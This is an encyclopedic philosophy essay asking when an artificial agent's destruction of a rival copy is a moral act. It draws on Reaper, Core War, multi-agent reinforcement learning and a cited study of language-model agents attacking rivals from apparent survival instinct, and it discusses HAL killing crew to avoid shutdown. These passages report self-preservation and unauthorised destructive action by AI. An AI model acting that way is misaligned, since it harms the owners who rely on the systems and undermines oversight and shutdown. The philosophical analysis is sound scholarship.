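# Machine moral agency: when a destructive act by an artificial agent is a moral act and when it is a reflex

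## The question, the example and the terms

Machine moral agency is the capacity of an artificial system to act for moral reasons and bear moral responsibility for the result. Philosophers disagree about what this capacity requires and whether a machine could ever have it. For a long time the answer had little practical importance, because when a program did damage, a programmer or operator could usually take the blame. It is less obvious that they can do so when a program chooses its own steps towards a goal, because its makers cannot always predict those steps.

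In an example that raises most of the disputed questions, two artificial agents run the same program and share a supply of electricity or computing time that can keep only one of them going. One destroys the other. The destruction may be an act for which others can judge the survivor, as they would judge a person who killed a rival for food, or it may be only something the survivor was built to produce, like the kick of a leg when a doctor taps below the knee.

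An agent, in this context, is something that acts in pursuit of goals, so even a chess program arguably qualifies. A moral agent can also act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. The survivor in the example is assumed to be an agent, but it may or may not be a moral agent.

Both agents run the same program, so if the program alone made the destroyer guilty, its victim would be equally guilty. The difference between them must lie outside the program, in where each started, what input each received, or chance.

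### Three versions of the example

In the coded version, a programmer has written a rule that deletes any rival the program finds. An early example is Reaper, a program on the Arpanet, the research network that preceded the internet. Reaper went through the network finding copies of its companion program, Creeper, and logging them out. *The "Worm" Programs* (Shoch and Hupp, 1982) describes Creeper as a demonstration by Bob Thomas of the firm Bolt Beranek and Newman. Creeper would start to print a file, stop, find another machine with the same operating system, move itself there and carry on. Ray Tomlinson wrote a version of Creeper that sometimes copied itself as well as moving. The paper dates this work only to the early 1970s.

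Tomlinson also wrote Reaper. In OSNews' 2014 *Interview with Ray Tomlinson on Creeper/Reaper*, he explained that a buggy self-copying program might replicate forever, and that this possibility led to Reaper. When asked for his motive, he gave a humbler one, the satisfaction of having done it. Either way, the reasons for deleting Creeper were Tomlinson's. Reaper needed only a way to search and a way to keep track of the roughly 28 machines it had visited.

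Reaper and Creeper fit the example only loosely because they were different programs. Core War fits it better. In this game, whose rules D. G. Jones and A. K. Dewdney published in 1984, two programs share a circular memory of 8,000 addresses and take turns executing one instruction each. A program loses when it reaches an instruction that cannot run. A letter from Bell Labs (1971) preserves the 1961 rules of a forerunner, Darwin, in which a player's programs formed a species and attacked only other species. One of the simplest Core War programs, Dwarf, is four lines long. It adds five to a counter, writes a zero at the address the counter points to, and repeats. A zero cannot be executed, so an opponent that reaches one loses. Dwarf has no test for whether an opponent is there and no rule for avoiding its own code. Its zeros miss that code because 8,000 is a multiple of five, so they land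 on the same addresses every lap. When two Dwarfs play each other, each wins 30 percent of the contests, and the remaining 40 percent end with no fatal hit. Because the programs are identical, the winner differs from the loser only in starting position and turn order.

In the trained version, the agent learns to remove competitors through trial and error under a reward, without anyone writing that rule. Training shapes its policy, a mapping from what it observes to what it does. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) reports something close to this in a game called Gathering. Two agents move around a grid collecting apples, which are worth one point each and grow back after a delay. An agent can also fire a beam at the other. Hits earn no points, but two of them take the other agent out of the game for a set time.

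To see how an agent can learn to do something that earns nothing, it helps to look at the learning rule. Each agent keeps an estimate, $Q(s,a)$, of how much reward will eventually follow if it takes action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step it corrects the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ is the situation that follows, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction and $\gamma$ discounts later rewards. Leibo and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so an apple 25 steps away still counts for $0.99^{25}$, or about 0.78, of an apple now. Firing the beam gives $r = 0$. But if firing tends to lead to situations with no competitor, where the agent collects more apples, the estimates for those situations rise, and the rule adds part of that rise to the estimate for firing.

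After 40 million steps of training, the agents that had learned where apples were scarce, or where a hit removed the rival for a long time, fired often, while those that had learned where apples were plentiful fired less. Leibo and colleagues add two details that bear on the moral question. Each agent treats the other as part of the environment and does not reason about what the other is learning, so its policy treats the rival much as it treats a wall. Researchers also regard this family of learning rules as a candidate theory of how animals form habits.

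In Gathering, unlike in the example, each agent had its own network and a removed agent came back. Researchers still use Gathering; for example, *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) runs it with removals that last 25 steps, and notes that aggression wastes time and lowers the group's total welfare.

In the reasoning version, the agent writes out reasons and then attacks. Some language models did this in a simulation described in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025). This version looks most like a person deciding to kill, and it is the hardest to assess.

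A large language model is a network with many adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers adjust the weights so that the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. Further training on sample answers, and on rewards for outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly, makes the model follow instructions and tend to keep to certain standards. When the model runs, it converts its input text into a probability for every possible next token. Software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers turn the model into an agent by adding a second program that scans the output for commands such as "delete this file", carries them out, and adds the results to the text for the model to continue from. The weights normally stay fixed throughout, so two agents with the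 same weights differ only in their input text, the tools they can use, and which tokens are randomly drawn. Even with identical text, one agent might write an order to attack and the other an offer to share.

### What is lost when a copy goes

"Destroying a copy" can mean several things, and they differ a good deal in how much they destroy.

The mildest destructive act is to end a running process. This loses the computation in progress and any unsaved data, but an operator can restart the program. Reaper did this much to Creeper. A Dwarf that wins in Core War also overwrites its rival's instructions, but only in the simulated memory, and the rival's player still has the original program.

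Erasing a language-model agent's memory removes the text of its task so far and any notes or files it has kept, which are all that distinguish it from other running copies. How much this matters depends on whether the memory exists anywhere else. Shoch and Hupp built an alarm clock out of a "worm", a program that ran as linked copies on several machines, and each copy held the full list of wake-up calls. When a machine failed, the remaining copies found another and loaded the program onto it, and no calls were lost. If an agent is halfway through a month of work and has no backup, its erased memory can't be recovered.

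Erasing an agent's weights is harmless when the attacker is an exact copy with its own weights file, because that file contains everything in the victim's. If the two agents share one file, an attacker that erases it also destroys what it needs for its own next start. The most that one copy can take from another is therefore the process and the memory. Losing the weights is serious when the victim is a different model or when the last file is erased, since nobody can start an agent again without its weights. Something like that has happened to Creeper and Reaper. When an OSNews interviewer asked Tomlinson whether he still had the code of either, he said no.

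Ending a process or wiping a memory may amount to a death, depending on whether the agent is the process or the memory. Philosophers have no agreed answer for software, but the example works without one.

### The victim's standing and the attacker's

Destroying a program may be wrong even if the program is not a moral patient, which is a being that others can wrong, or harm in a way that matters morally. Infants and many animals are moral patients on most views. Whether any AI system is one remains unsettled, and it is very doubtful that a four-line program could be. But the destroyed program usually belongs to somebody. It may hold a company's records or run a hospital's schedule, and whoever destroys it harms the people who relied on it.

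Programmers judged programs by this standard long before anyone worried about the welfare of software. The worms at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto ran at night on colleagues' idle machines, where someone might have left a disk in the drive. Shoch and Hupp said that writing to such a disk would be "a profoundly antisocial act", and out of concern for the disk's owner they gave the worms no code that could do it. Reaper gave no cause for such a complaint, because the operators of the machines it visited were collaborators who had given permission for the software it travelled on.

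Whether the victim is a moral patient also has no bearing on whether the attacker is a moral agent. A vandal who burns a manuscript is a moral agent destroying something that is not a moral patient. A lamb can suffer, but hardly anyone thinks a wolf does wrong by killing it. Someone convinced that language models have feelings would have reason to care what happened to the victim, but would still need a separate argument for blaming the attacker.

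That argument requires an account of how the survivor came to act. A reflex is a fixed response to a stimulus that does not depend on the agent's goals or reasons, such as the knee jerk. An automatic action comes from habit or skill, without deliberation, but the agent's goals still guide it, as when an experienced driver brakes. Deliberation is weighing considerations for and against an act beforehand, where the weighing affects what the agent does.

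Reflex, automatic action and deliberation correspond only roughly to the coded, trained and reasoning agents. Dwarf doesn't even have a reflex, because it fires whether or not there is anything to fire at. The trained agent seems to act from habit, but the finding about scarcity compares agents that learned in different conditions, so it doesn't show whether the same agent would hold its fire if apples became plentiful. That kind of flexibility, which philosophers call reasons-responsiveness, separates a guided act from a fixed one. The reasoning agent writes out considerations before it attacks, but this is deliberation only if they had some influence on the attack.

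### Three verdicts, and two senses of "responsible"

People who argue about a case like this often switch between three verdicts without noticing: that the outcome was bad, that the act was wrong, and that the agent is to blame.

A bad outcome can occur without any agent, as when a server room floods. Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running one night and came back to find about a hundred machines crashed around the building. They guessed that one copy had become corrupted and that the worm then kept spreading to new machines, each of which crashed in turn. The outcome was bad, but it would be strange to say that the worm acted wrongly. If anyone was careless, it was the researchers, although they had built in a message to stop every copy.

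An act can also be wrong without having a bad outcome. Suppose an agent deliberately wipes a rival's memory against its owner's orders, not knowing that a backup will restore everything within a minute. If the agent is capable of doing wrong, it has done wrong, even though nobody has lost anything. Someone can also do wrong without deserving blame. A technician who deletes a customer's agent because of a well-forged order wrongs the customer, but most people would excuse the technician. Reaper's case involves no bad outcome, no wrongdoing and no blame.

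On a common view, an act can be wrong only if whoever did it could have been guided by the reasons against it, which is why the wolf does no wrong. If that view is right, the coded agent does no wrong either, and any wrong belongs to the person who wrote the rule or set it running. For the trained and reasoning agents, the second verdict, unlike the first, would then already depend on whether they are moral agents.

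*Two Faces of Responsibility* (Gary Watson, 1996) distinguishes two senses of responsibility. An act is attributable to an agent if it expresses the agent's values or character, and others may think worse of the agent for it. An agent is accountable for an act if others may fairly blame or sanction it. On Watson's view, accountability requires more, because it is unfair to impose the burden of sanctions on someone who had no reasonable chance to avoid them. A man whose upbringing left him cruel may do things that express his character, but it may still be unclear how much punishment he deserves for them. David Shoemaker, in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), argued for a third notion between the two. An agent is answerable for an act if it makes sense to ask why it did this and not something else, and to expect its own reasons in reply.

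A trained agent has at least a stable disposition that its acts can express. Leibo and colleagues treat cooperativeness as a property of whole policies and single actions only as signs of it, which is close to how people talk about character. It is less clear whether a disposition to fire a beam amounts to a value. The reasoning agent seems to go further, since it will answer anyone who asks why it attacked, but giving a reason does not show that it attacked for that reason. Accountability is the hardest to extend to either agent, because it requires that the agent had a fair chance to do otherwise and that it could feel a sanction or at least take it into account.

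## What an artificial agent would need to be a moral agent

Philosophers disagree about what would make a machine a moral agent partly because they want to use the term for different purposes. Some want to identify whatever is producing harm so that someone can stop it, while others want to identify what people may fairly blame.

### Agency without a mind

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders give the least demanding account in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They wanted to discuss the good and evil that software does without first settling whether software has a mind, so their three conditions for agency don't mention mental states. A system is interactive if it changes its state in response to a stimulus, autonomous if it can also change its state without one, and adaptable if it can change the rules by which its state changes. A system that meets all three conditions is an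 agent, and it is a moral agent if its actions can do good or evil.

Each condition holds only at a "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer chooses to track. A learning agent in Gathering looks adaptable to an observer who tracks only what it does, because experience changes how it responds to a rival. If the observer also tracks the estimates $Q(s,a)$ and the formula that corrects them, the agent's rules never change, because the estimates are now part of its state and the formula stays the same. The same machine in the same training run is therefore an agent under the first description but not under the second.

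Floridi and Sanders accept this consequence. The answer still isn't arbitrary, because some levels suit a given purpose better than others. Someone deciding whether to let the agent run beside other people's programs needs to know how its behaviour might change, and can leave the formula to the engineers.

They then treat morality as a threshold on the features the observer tracks. Suppose the observer counts the processes an agent ends without their owner's permission, and sets the limit at zero. The agent is morally good if it never ends such a process, and morally evil if it does so even once.

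Floridi and Sanders separate evil from blame. On their view, an artificial agent can be accountable for an action, meaning that it is the source of the action's good or evil, without being responsible for it. This is much weaker than accountability in Watson's sense, which makes blame or sanctions fair. If the survivor ends its rival's process against the owner's wishes, Floridi and Sanders can call the survivor evil, but this adds little to the verdict that the outcome was bad beyond identifying its source. Identifying the source can still help, because an operator who knows which agent is deleting things can modify it or shut it down without needing a theory of machine minds.

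The obvious problem with Floridi and Sanders's criteria is that many other things meet them. A spam filter reacts to incoming messages, updates itself overnight, and learns from what its users mark as junk. It can also do harm, such as by hiding a letter from a hospital. By their criteria it therefore counts as a moral agent, and if the limit is zero lost letters, losing one makes it evil. Floridi and Sanders also extend moral agency to animals and organisations, and they list this wider class of moral agents as the main drawback of their approach. People who think that a wolf does no wrong would need a new way to explain what it lacks.

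*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, a 2008 reply to Floridi and Sanders, uses the same levels of abstraction to show differences between computers and human moral agents, so the method doesn't by itself favour a wider class of moral agents. Brey (2014) keeps most of the benefit of the wider class without adopting it. He calls the parts of a network that have moral implications "moral factors", and reserves moral agency for things that can deliberate morally. An investigator can then name the spam filter as a factor in a missed operation without calling it evil.

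In papers from 2006 and 2009, the philosopher James Moor distinguished four kinds of agent. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose operation has good or bad effects, such as a watch that helps a worker arrive on time. An implicit ethical agent has built-in limits that prevent bad outcomes. An explicit ethical agent works out what to do from ethical principles. A full ethical agent can also do this, and it has consciousness, free will and intentionality, meaning that it has states, such as beliefs, that are about something.

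Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, illustrate Moor's scheme with toasters. A plain toaster that burns someone's hand is an ethical-impact agent. A toaster with a warning light for hot surfaces is an implicit ethical agent. An explicit ethical toaster would switch on the same light because it reasoned that it should warn people. Formosa and colleagues add that even this toaster does too little to count as a moral agent. A machine that could reason this way across a wide range of new cases might count as one in a limited sense.

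By this scheme, Shoch and Hupp's worms were implicit ethical agents with respect to their colleagues' disks, because they had no code for writing to a disk. Reaper and the Gathering agents were at most ethical-impact agents. A language model whose developers trained it to refuse certain requests is at least an implicit ethical agent. It is an explicit one if ethical considerations help determine what it does, but this is hard to establish from outside, because a system that reasons and one that responds to a simple trigger can behave identically.

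Moor's scheme is better at describing how a machine handles ethics than at assigning guilt. An explicit ethical agent might correctly conclude that destroying its rival is wrong, and then do it anyway. In a person, that would be one of the clearest cases for blame. Whether the machine is to blame depends on the properties Moor reserves for full ethical agents: consciousness, intentionality and free will. He groups these together, although philosophers dispute them separately. A machine might have intentionality, meaning states that are about things, without being conscious, and the scheme has no category for such a machine.

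### Choice, knowledge and intention

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Himma (2009) set out what he took to be the generally accepted conditions for moral agency. On this account, an agent is a moral agent if and only if it can freely choose its acts and knows right from wrong.

Himma divides knowing right from wrong into four abilities. A moral agent understands concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible". It understands basic principles, such as that it is wrong to harm people who have done nothing to warrant it. It can recognise the facts that make a principle relevant, such as that someone is pointing a loaded gun at another person's head. And it can apply the principle correctly to clear cases, for example by recognising that the rule against murder forbids setting fire to someone.

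The coded and trained agents have none of these abilities. A Gathering agent estimates how much reward firing will bring, but does not represent whether firing is wrong. Given a description of a shared server, a language model can usually at least write that the other program belongs to someone and that deleting it without permission would be wrong. A longer exam would not show whether it understands those sentences.

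Himma's condition of free choice requires, at the very least, that an agent be the direct cause of its behaviour. He gives the example of a person, B, who does not act freely after somebody injects B with a drug that causes uncontrollable anger. But Dwarf directly causes the zeros it writes without choosing them. And if B hits someone, B's own rage directly causes the blow, so a lack of directness can't be what excuses B. The excuse seems to be that the drug took away B's ability to hold back. To be usable, the condition therefore needs an account of control and of when an outside influence removes it. Such an account matters a good deal for a machine whose dispositions all came from its makers. Himma also argues that each capacity presupposes consciousness. If he is right, the reasoning agent could fail to qualify however well it answered.

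In *Computer systems*, Johnson (2006) starts from similar traditional conditions and reaches a firmer conclusion. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute paraphrases them, the first conditions are that an agent has internal mental states, including intentions, and that these states cause its outward behaviour. Johnson counts five conditions and grants that computers meet four. But she argues that computers have no mental states, and that even if people could interpret them as having some, they would still lack "intendings to act", which arise from an agent's freedom.

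Johnson distinguishes computers from natural things like rocks and weather. A landslide and a running program both behave by necessity, but somebody made the program for a purpose and somebody put it to use. She therefore calls computers moral entities, which take part in human actions along with the people who design and use them.

This view fits Reaper, which was only Tomlinson's means of removing Creeper. It fits Gathering less well, because Leibo and colleagues meant to create learners and see what they would do, but did not intend any particular shot.

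Johnson could reply that the intention to create and run the learning system is enough. But that intention explains little about why a language model ordered the deletion of its rival when it could have offered to share. This doesn't show that the model had an intention of its own. Perhaps nobody intended the deletion. It would then resemble an accident, and the remaining question would be whether someone was negligent.

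Her claim that computers *cannot* have intentions is also open to dispute. Some philosophers hold that an internal state is an intention if it represents a goal and causes behaviour that serves the goal, whether or not the state is conscious. On that view a program could have intentions of its own, even if its makers' purposes explain how it got them.

### Thinking about one's own thoughts

Daniel Dennett examined the problem using HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which kills members of its crew when two of them plan to disconnect it. His essay appeared in 1997 as *When Hal Kills, Who's to Blame?*, and the MIT Press republished it online as *Did HAL Commit Murder?* (2020).

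Dennett begins with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in the first game of their 1996 match. He calls it an intentional system, meaning that people can predict and explain its behaviour by attributing to it beliefs, desires and enough rationality to act on them. He also argues that Deep Blue won the game and its designers did not, because they did not find the moves. For example, Deep Blue took a stray pawn while Kasparov was attacking its king, which Murray Campbell, one of the designers, would never have dared to do. In Dennett's view, the designers deserve congratulations much as Kasparov's teachers do.

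An agent needs much more to be morally responsible than to deserve credit for a chess game. Dennett thinks it needs higher-order intentionality, meaning beliefs about its own beliefs and desires about its own desires. Deep Blue avoids searching the same line of play twice, but its designers fixed that policy, and it can't notice or criticise its own habits. HAL apparently can, since it remarks that it has never seen anything quite like this before and complains of a suspicion that it can't get rid of. Dennett doesn't require emotion, because a lack of feeling doesn't excuse a cold-blooded murderer, but he does require some knowledge of the world and a little understanding of what human life is like.

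Dennett points out that once engineers had one HAL, they could copy it by the thousand. The copies would have the same capacities, so if the survivor in the example passes Dennett's test, its victim would have passed too, and both can be moral agents though only one is guilty.

Even an agent that passes may have an excuse, and Dennett considers insanity, brainwashing and duress on HAL's behalf. Duress bears closely on the example. Dennett argues that disconnecting HAL would have been assault, not murder, because the astronaut removed its memory boxes without smashing them. But if HAL couldn't tell disconnection from death, that ignorance might be excusable, and HAL would have some claim to self-defence. The survivor's claim is weaker, because its rival has made no attack and only needs the same electricity. Dennett says that a person who lets someone die out of fear for their own life is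 not a murderer. That reasoning might cover an agent that keeps its own share of the power, but it doesn't cover one that deletes its rival.

A common complaint about Dennett's approach is that it attributes beliefs and desires too easily. For example, saying that a thermostat "wants" the room at 20 degrees predicts what it will do. The complaint is stronger for language models, which produce text about their own doubts as fluently as about anything else because they were trained on text by people who had doubts. But Dennett's contrast between Deep Blue and HAL suggests a stricter test of whether anything the model registers about its own plan can change the plan. If an agent writes that it is about to delete a program with no backup, and this makes no difference to what it does, the sentence is poor evidence that the agent has beliefs about its own aims.

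### Whether language models are agents at all

Formosa and colleagues deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. Their benchmark is a bacterium, which swims towards nutrients and away from harmful substances, constantly adjusting to stay alive. They argue that AI systems pursue objectives that developers chose for them, and that language models respond within the limits of their training without learning from what happens as they run. This standard requires much more than acting in pursuit of goals, which is the sense in which the survivor is an agent.

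The argument about objectives proves too much because it also applies to the bacterium, which got its goal from natural selection and can't revise it. The difference, if there is one, may be that the bacterium's goal is its own survival, so something is at stake for it. But the survivor in the example has much the same goal. A program that fights for electricity to keep itself running is closer to the bacterium than a chatbot is, although it doesn't build and repair its own body as a cell does.

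Many artificial agents learn from experience even though their models' weights do not change. An agent that writes a note on Monday and reads it on Tuesday may act differently because of what happened on Monday.

Formosa and colleagues are more persuasive about full autonomy, which requires values that an agent has made its own and can examine and revise. Language models get their values from training, and Formosa and colleagues compare them to people whose oppressive upbringing left them unable to question what they were taught. Autonomy also requires worthwhile options. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of a man stuck in a pit, who is hardly directing his own life because he can choose only whether to drink a drop of water now or later.

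Two programs sharing a supply that can keep only one of them running are in a similar position to people in a lifeboat with too little water, who remain moral agents. A shortage of options may excuse an act, as it does in cases of duress, but it doesn't remove the capacity to act rightly or wrongly. Formosa and colleagues allow that some future system could have a limited moral agency without being conscious, perhaps by combining learned judgement with explicit ethical rules.

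### Sampling and choosing

*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) argues that language models, and other systems that generate outputs in the same way, are not morally responsible for what they do. Keshet reasons that only an agent with commitments can be morally responsible, and that having a commitment requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own. An agent with both has free will in the sense that matters for responsibility. Keshet holds that language models have neither, so the responsibility stays with the people and institutions that design, deploy and use them.

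Keshet uses two examples to explain what he means by "intrinsic". When someone sees a dog and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", the thought means something to that person, who is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer that shows 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is faulty, not mistaken. Its intentionality is derived, and Keshet thinks a language model's is too.

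His title refers to the random draw by which software picks each token. The model gives every possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, a setting outside the network that an operator can change. Suppose there are only two possible continuations, "attack" and "share", and the score for "attack" is higher by 1. The model attacks 73 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 percent at 0.5, and the rate approaches 100 percent as the temperature approaches zero.

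Keshet argues that drawing from such probabilities is not choosing, because randomness makes an outcome hard to predict without making it anyone's own. This seems right. If two copies of an agent have the same 73 percent disposition to attack, and one attacks while the other offers to share only because of the draw, the draw is no reason to think worse of the attacker's character.

But the same arithmetic shows that the point about sampling proves little. Near a temperature of zero, sampling is almost deterministic, and the model still attacks. The network therefore scored "attack" above "share" before sampling began. If the model chooses at all, it does so in that scoring, and Keshet needs a separate argument that the scoring isn't a choice.

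Keshet argues that developers train these models to predict the next token in human text, and that this objective captures statistical regularities in language, not meaning or truth. He adds that sampling plays no part in training. That is a fair description of pre-training, but later training with rewards does use sampled outputs. A reward for code that runs depends on whether the code runs, not just on how people usually write code. This weakens one of Keshet's reasons for saying that a model can't understand anything, though it doesn't show that a model does.

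Keshet responds to an objection from compatibilists, who hold that an action can be free even if earlier events fully caused it, as long as they did so in the right way, usually through a process that responds to reasons. Keshet says he can accept this without giving up his position, because statistical correlations, rather than reasons, govern a language model's behaviour. But the same behaviour could be correctly described in terms of both correlations and reasons, just as a description of a person's neurons doesn't mention the person's reasons but doesn't show that the person has none.

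A better test is to change the reasons and see whether the behaviour changes. Researchers could tell the agent that its rival has a backup, or has none, or runs a hospital's schedule. If the agent attacked less often when more was at stake, however they worded the information, it would be hard to argue that its behaviour came only from correlations in any sense that excludes reasons. Keshet could still insist that the model must recognise the reasons *as* reasons. Many compatibilists would agree with him, but facts about sampling don't settle whether the model does so.

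Functionalists object that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role, so a machine could have one. Keshet replies that a system may match a mind's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. A functionalist can accept that. Most functionalists would deny that an enormous table with a stored reply to every possible question had a person's mental states, even if its answers matched the person's, because its internal organisation is wrong.

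To answer them, Keshet has to say what organisation language models lack or argue that no organisation would be enough. He does some of each. He says that models trained only on text connect words only to other words, and he cites studies in which models that also take in images or sound make too little use of them. This criticism applies to particular models, and later ones might avoid it. He also relies on John Searle's 1980 argument that following rules for manipulating symbols never amounts to understanding. If Searle is right, no program understands anything merely by running, and the details of sampling add nothing to the argument.

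I find the point about commitments stronger, or at least it is the part of the argument that a critic of Keshet would find hardest to answer.

Keshet observes that a model may write in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking one, with no way to reconcile the two statements or treat either as binding. People also contradict themselves, but others can hold them to what they said.

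It is unclear, though, what would be making the promise. Two conversations with the same weights may share no memory. They are then much like the two copies in the example, and a promise made by one need not bind the other. An agent with a month of notes is a better candidate. Researchers could ask it to promise not to touch its rival, make the promise hard to keep, and see whether it keeps it and whether it treats a lapse as a failure. Keshet would probably call even a perfect record a simulation of commitment, but by then he and his critics would disagree only about what to call the machine's behavior.

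### Acceptable behaviour and moral agency

In *Black Box Deployed*, Brophy (2025) avoids this dispute by assuming that language models have no moral agency and setting the question of responsibility aside. He proposes ten criteria for judging whether a model behaves well enough for morally serious work, such as driving a public bus: moral concordance (agreement with widely accepted moral principles), context sensitivity, normative integrity, metaethical awareness, system resilience, trustworthiness, corrigibility (openness to correction), partial transparency, functional autonomy and moral imagination.

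These criteria can't serve as a test of moral agency, though they may be sensible standards for a bus, because people who fail them are often moral agents. A murderer violates accepted moral principles and may resist all correction, yet people still blame him. And a bus that met all ten criteria might deserve its passengers' trust without being to blame for a crash. Brophy also accepts reasons that a model composes after the act, if they are intelligible and morally sound. Such reasons can help an operator decide whether to keep using the model, but they may have had nothing to do with what it did.

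The table applies each account to the three versions of the example. Several entries extend an account to a kind of machine its author did not discuss.

| Account | Coded agent | Trained agent | Reasoning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floridi and Sanders: interactive, autonomous and adaptable | No, because its rules never change | Yes while it is learning, if its policy counts as its rules | Yes if its notes count as part of its rules; no if only its weights do |
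| Moor: four kinds | Ethical-impact agent | Ethical-impact agent | Implicit ethical agent if training gave it limits; explicit if ethical considerations help determine the act |
| Himma: free choice and knowledge of right and wrong | No | No, because it has no moral concepts | Unsettled: it can write the right answers, but its understanding and freedom are in doubt |
| Johnson: intentions of its own | No | No | No |
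| Dennett: higher-order intentionality | No | No | Only if what it registers about its own aims can change them |
| Formosa and colleagues: self-directed goals and values | No | No | No for current systems; a limited form may be possible later |
| Keshet: commitments that it owns | No | No | No |
| Brophy: acceptable behaviour, not agency | Not applicable | Not applicable | Probably unacceptable, if nobody authorised the attack |

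The coded agent is not a moral agent under any of these accounts. They differ on the other two, and one way to sort out the disagreement is to ask who might change their mind if they could read a complete and readable record of everything that happened inside the machine.

The record could show whether the agent's view of its own plan had any effect on the plan, which might matter to Dennett. It could also show whether ethical considerations helped to produce the attack, which would settle where the reasoning agent belongs in Moor's scheme. These disagreements are about facts, even if nobody can yet obtain all of them.

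Floridi and Sanders could agree with Johnson on every fact about the trained agent, including that it has no mental states, and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent, because Floridi and Sanders use the term for a source of good or evil and Johnson uses it for something that acts on its own intentions. The choice of term still matters, because an engineer who hears that a program was the "moral agent" behind a deletion may stop looking for the person who should have prevented it.

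Keshet's position depends on both factual and conceptual claims. A record showing that the agent weighed reasons and kept its commitments would count against his claim about control. He also allows that intrinsic intentionality may have a physical basis, so the record might contain evidence of that too, but he says little about what a reader should look for beyond some contact with the world outside text. Himma's claim about consciousness also has a factual part, whether a machine is conscious, and a conceptual part, whether a moral agent has to be.

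## Whether moral agency requires consciousness

Himma's claim that a moral agent has to be conscious can refer to phenomenal consciousness or access consciousness. A mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as there is with a toothache. It is access conscious if its content is available for use elsewhere in the mind, such as in memory and reasoning. In people the two usually go together. Someone with a toothache feels it, and can also mention it, plan around it and ring a dentist. A philosophical zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly as a human does but has no experience, would have only access consciousness, so it would ring the dentist without feeling any pain.

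Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, takes it as obvious that a moral agent needs access consciousness. The dispute is about whether it also needs subjective experience. A language-model agent arguably has some access consciousness already, since what it reads in its notes can affect what it writes and which commands it issues.

The consciousness requirement also concerns whether something is a moral agent at all, not whether it is conscious during each act. An experienced driver may brake without being aware of it and is still to blame if the braking was careless. Madva (2019), in *Equal Rights for Zombies?*, describes Zed, an ordinary man who has short spells in which he talks and acts as usual but experiences nothing. During one spell he tearfully tells a friend how sorry he is. Madva thinks the friend might reasonably want to have the conversation again after learning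 this. Some acts, such as apologies, may require feeling, but many don't. Zed can be a responsible agent because he has feelings at other times. The survivor in the example may never experience anything.

### Why experience might be necessary

Himma starts from accountability, which he takes to be part of what moral agency means. He argues that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame, and that such beings are conscious. His two conditions lead him to the same conclusion, because free choice involves deliberation, knowledge of right and wrong involves understanding, and he thinks both deliberation and understanding require consciousness.

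Deliberation does not obviously require conscious experience. A chess program compares many lines of play and selects one, presumably without experiencing anything. Anyone who objects that this is only calculation has to explain what deliberation involves beyond calculation.

Véliz (2021) argues in *Moral zombies* that moral agency requires sentience, which she defines as the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. This is narrower than phenomenal consciousness, because a being might see colours without feeling pleasure or pain. Her moral zombies give to charity and betray their friends just as people do, but never feel remorse or sympathy. She argues that they could not be moral agents, and that algorithms can't be either, for the same reason. On her account, an agent acts for a moral reason only if the reason matters to it, and things matter only to a being that can feel. Algorithms feel nothing,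 so they can't act for moral reasons.

Suppose a woman asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts, and the zombie moves. Véliz doubts that it has responded to her reason, since it has never felt pain. Similarly, a robot that offers to carry someone's heavy shopping has followed an instruction, and what people call its values are items on a list with numerical weights. Like Hume, Véliz holds that beliefs alone don't move anyone to act morally. In her view, an agent can change course in response to reasons only if it can feel moved by them. On this view, Moor's four kinds of agent become three, because anything that could work out what is right from ethical principles would also be a full ethical agent.

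Véliz also claims that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons, only program it, and that a chess program with moral objections to its work could at least shut itself off in protest. This was true of most software in 2021, but it is a poor description of a language-model agent, which may abandon a task after reading about the people it would hurt. Véliz could reply that the agent is just following more elaborate instructions. But then the agent's flexibility would not be evidence for or against its moral agency, and her argument would depend entirely on the claim about feeling.

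She also has a practical worry that if people start to blame algorithms, those who design and deploy them will escape blame and become reckless. That could happen, but it doesn't have to, because blaming one party doesn't require blaming another less. Someone who hires a killer is guilty of murder even though the killer is guilty too.

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, discuss weapons that choose their own targets. According to *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), an exposition of their paper, they thought existing objections to these weapons were too contingent, because they might not apply to a better machine. They offered two objections meant to apply however much the machines improve.

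The first argument is that no set of rules captures morality. However long the list, some unforeseen case will require judgement, which programmers cannot write down. Véliz makes a similar point with the example of a robot that is ordered not to make people cry and so cannot vaccinate children. A programmer can add an exception for vaccination, but not for every case that nobody has thought of.

This is a good argument against relying on the coded agent. It has less force against the others, because nobody wrote down the policy that a Gathering agent learned, or most of what a language model does. Semler answers more generally that a problem with rules is a problem with how engineers program machines and has nothing to do with consciousness. Purves and colleagues mention "phenomenal quality" as a plausible requirement of moral judgement, but Semler finds that they don't explain why lacking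 it would rule a machine out.

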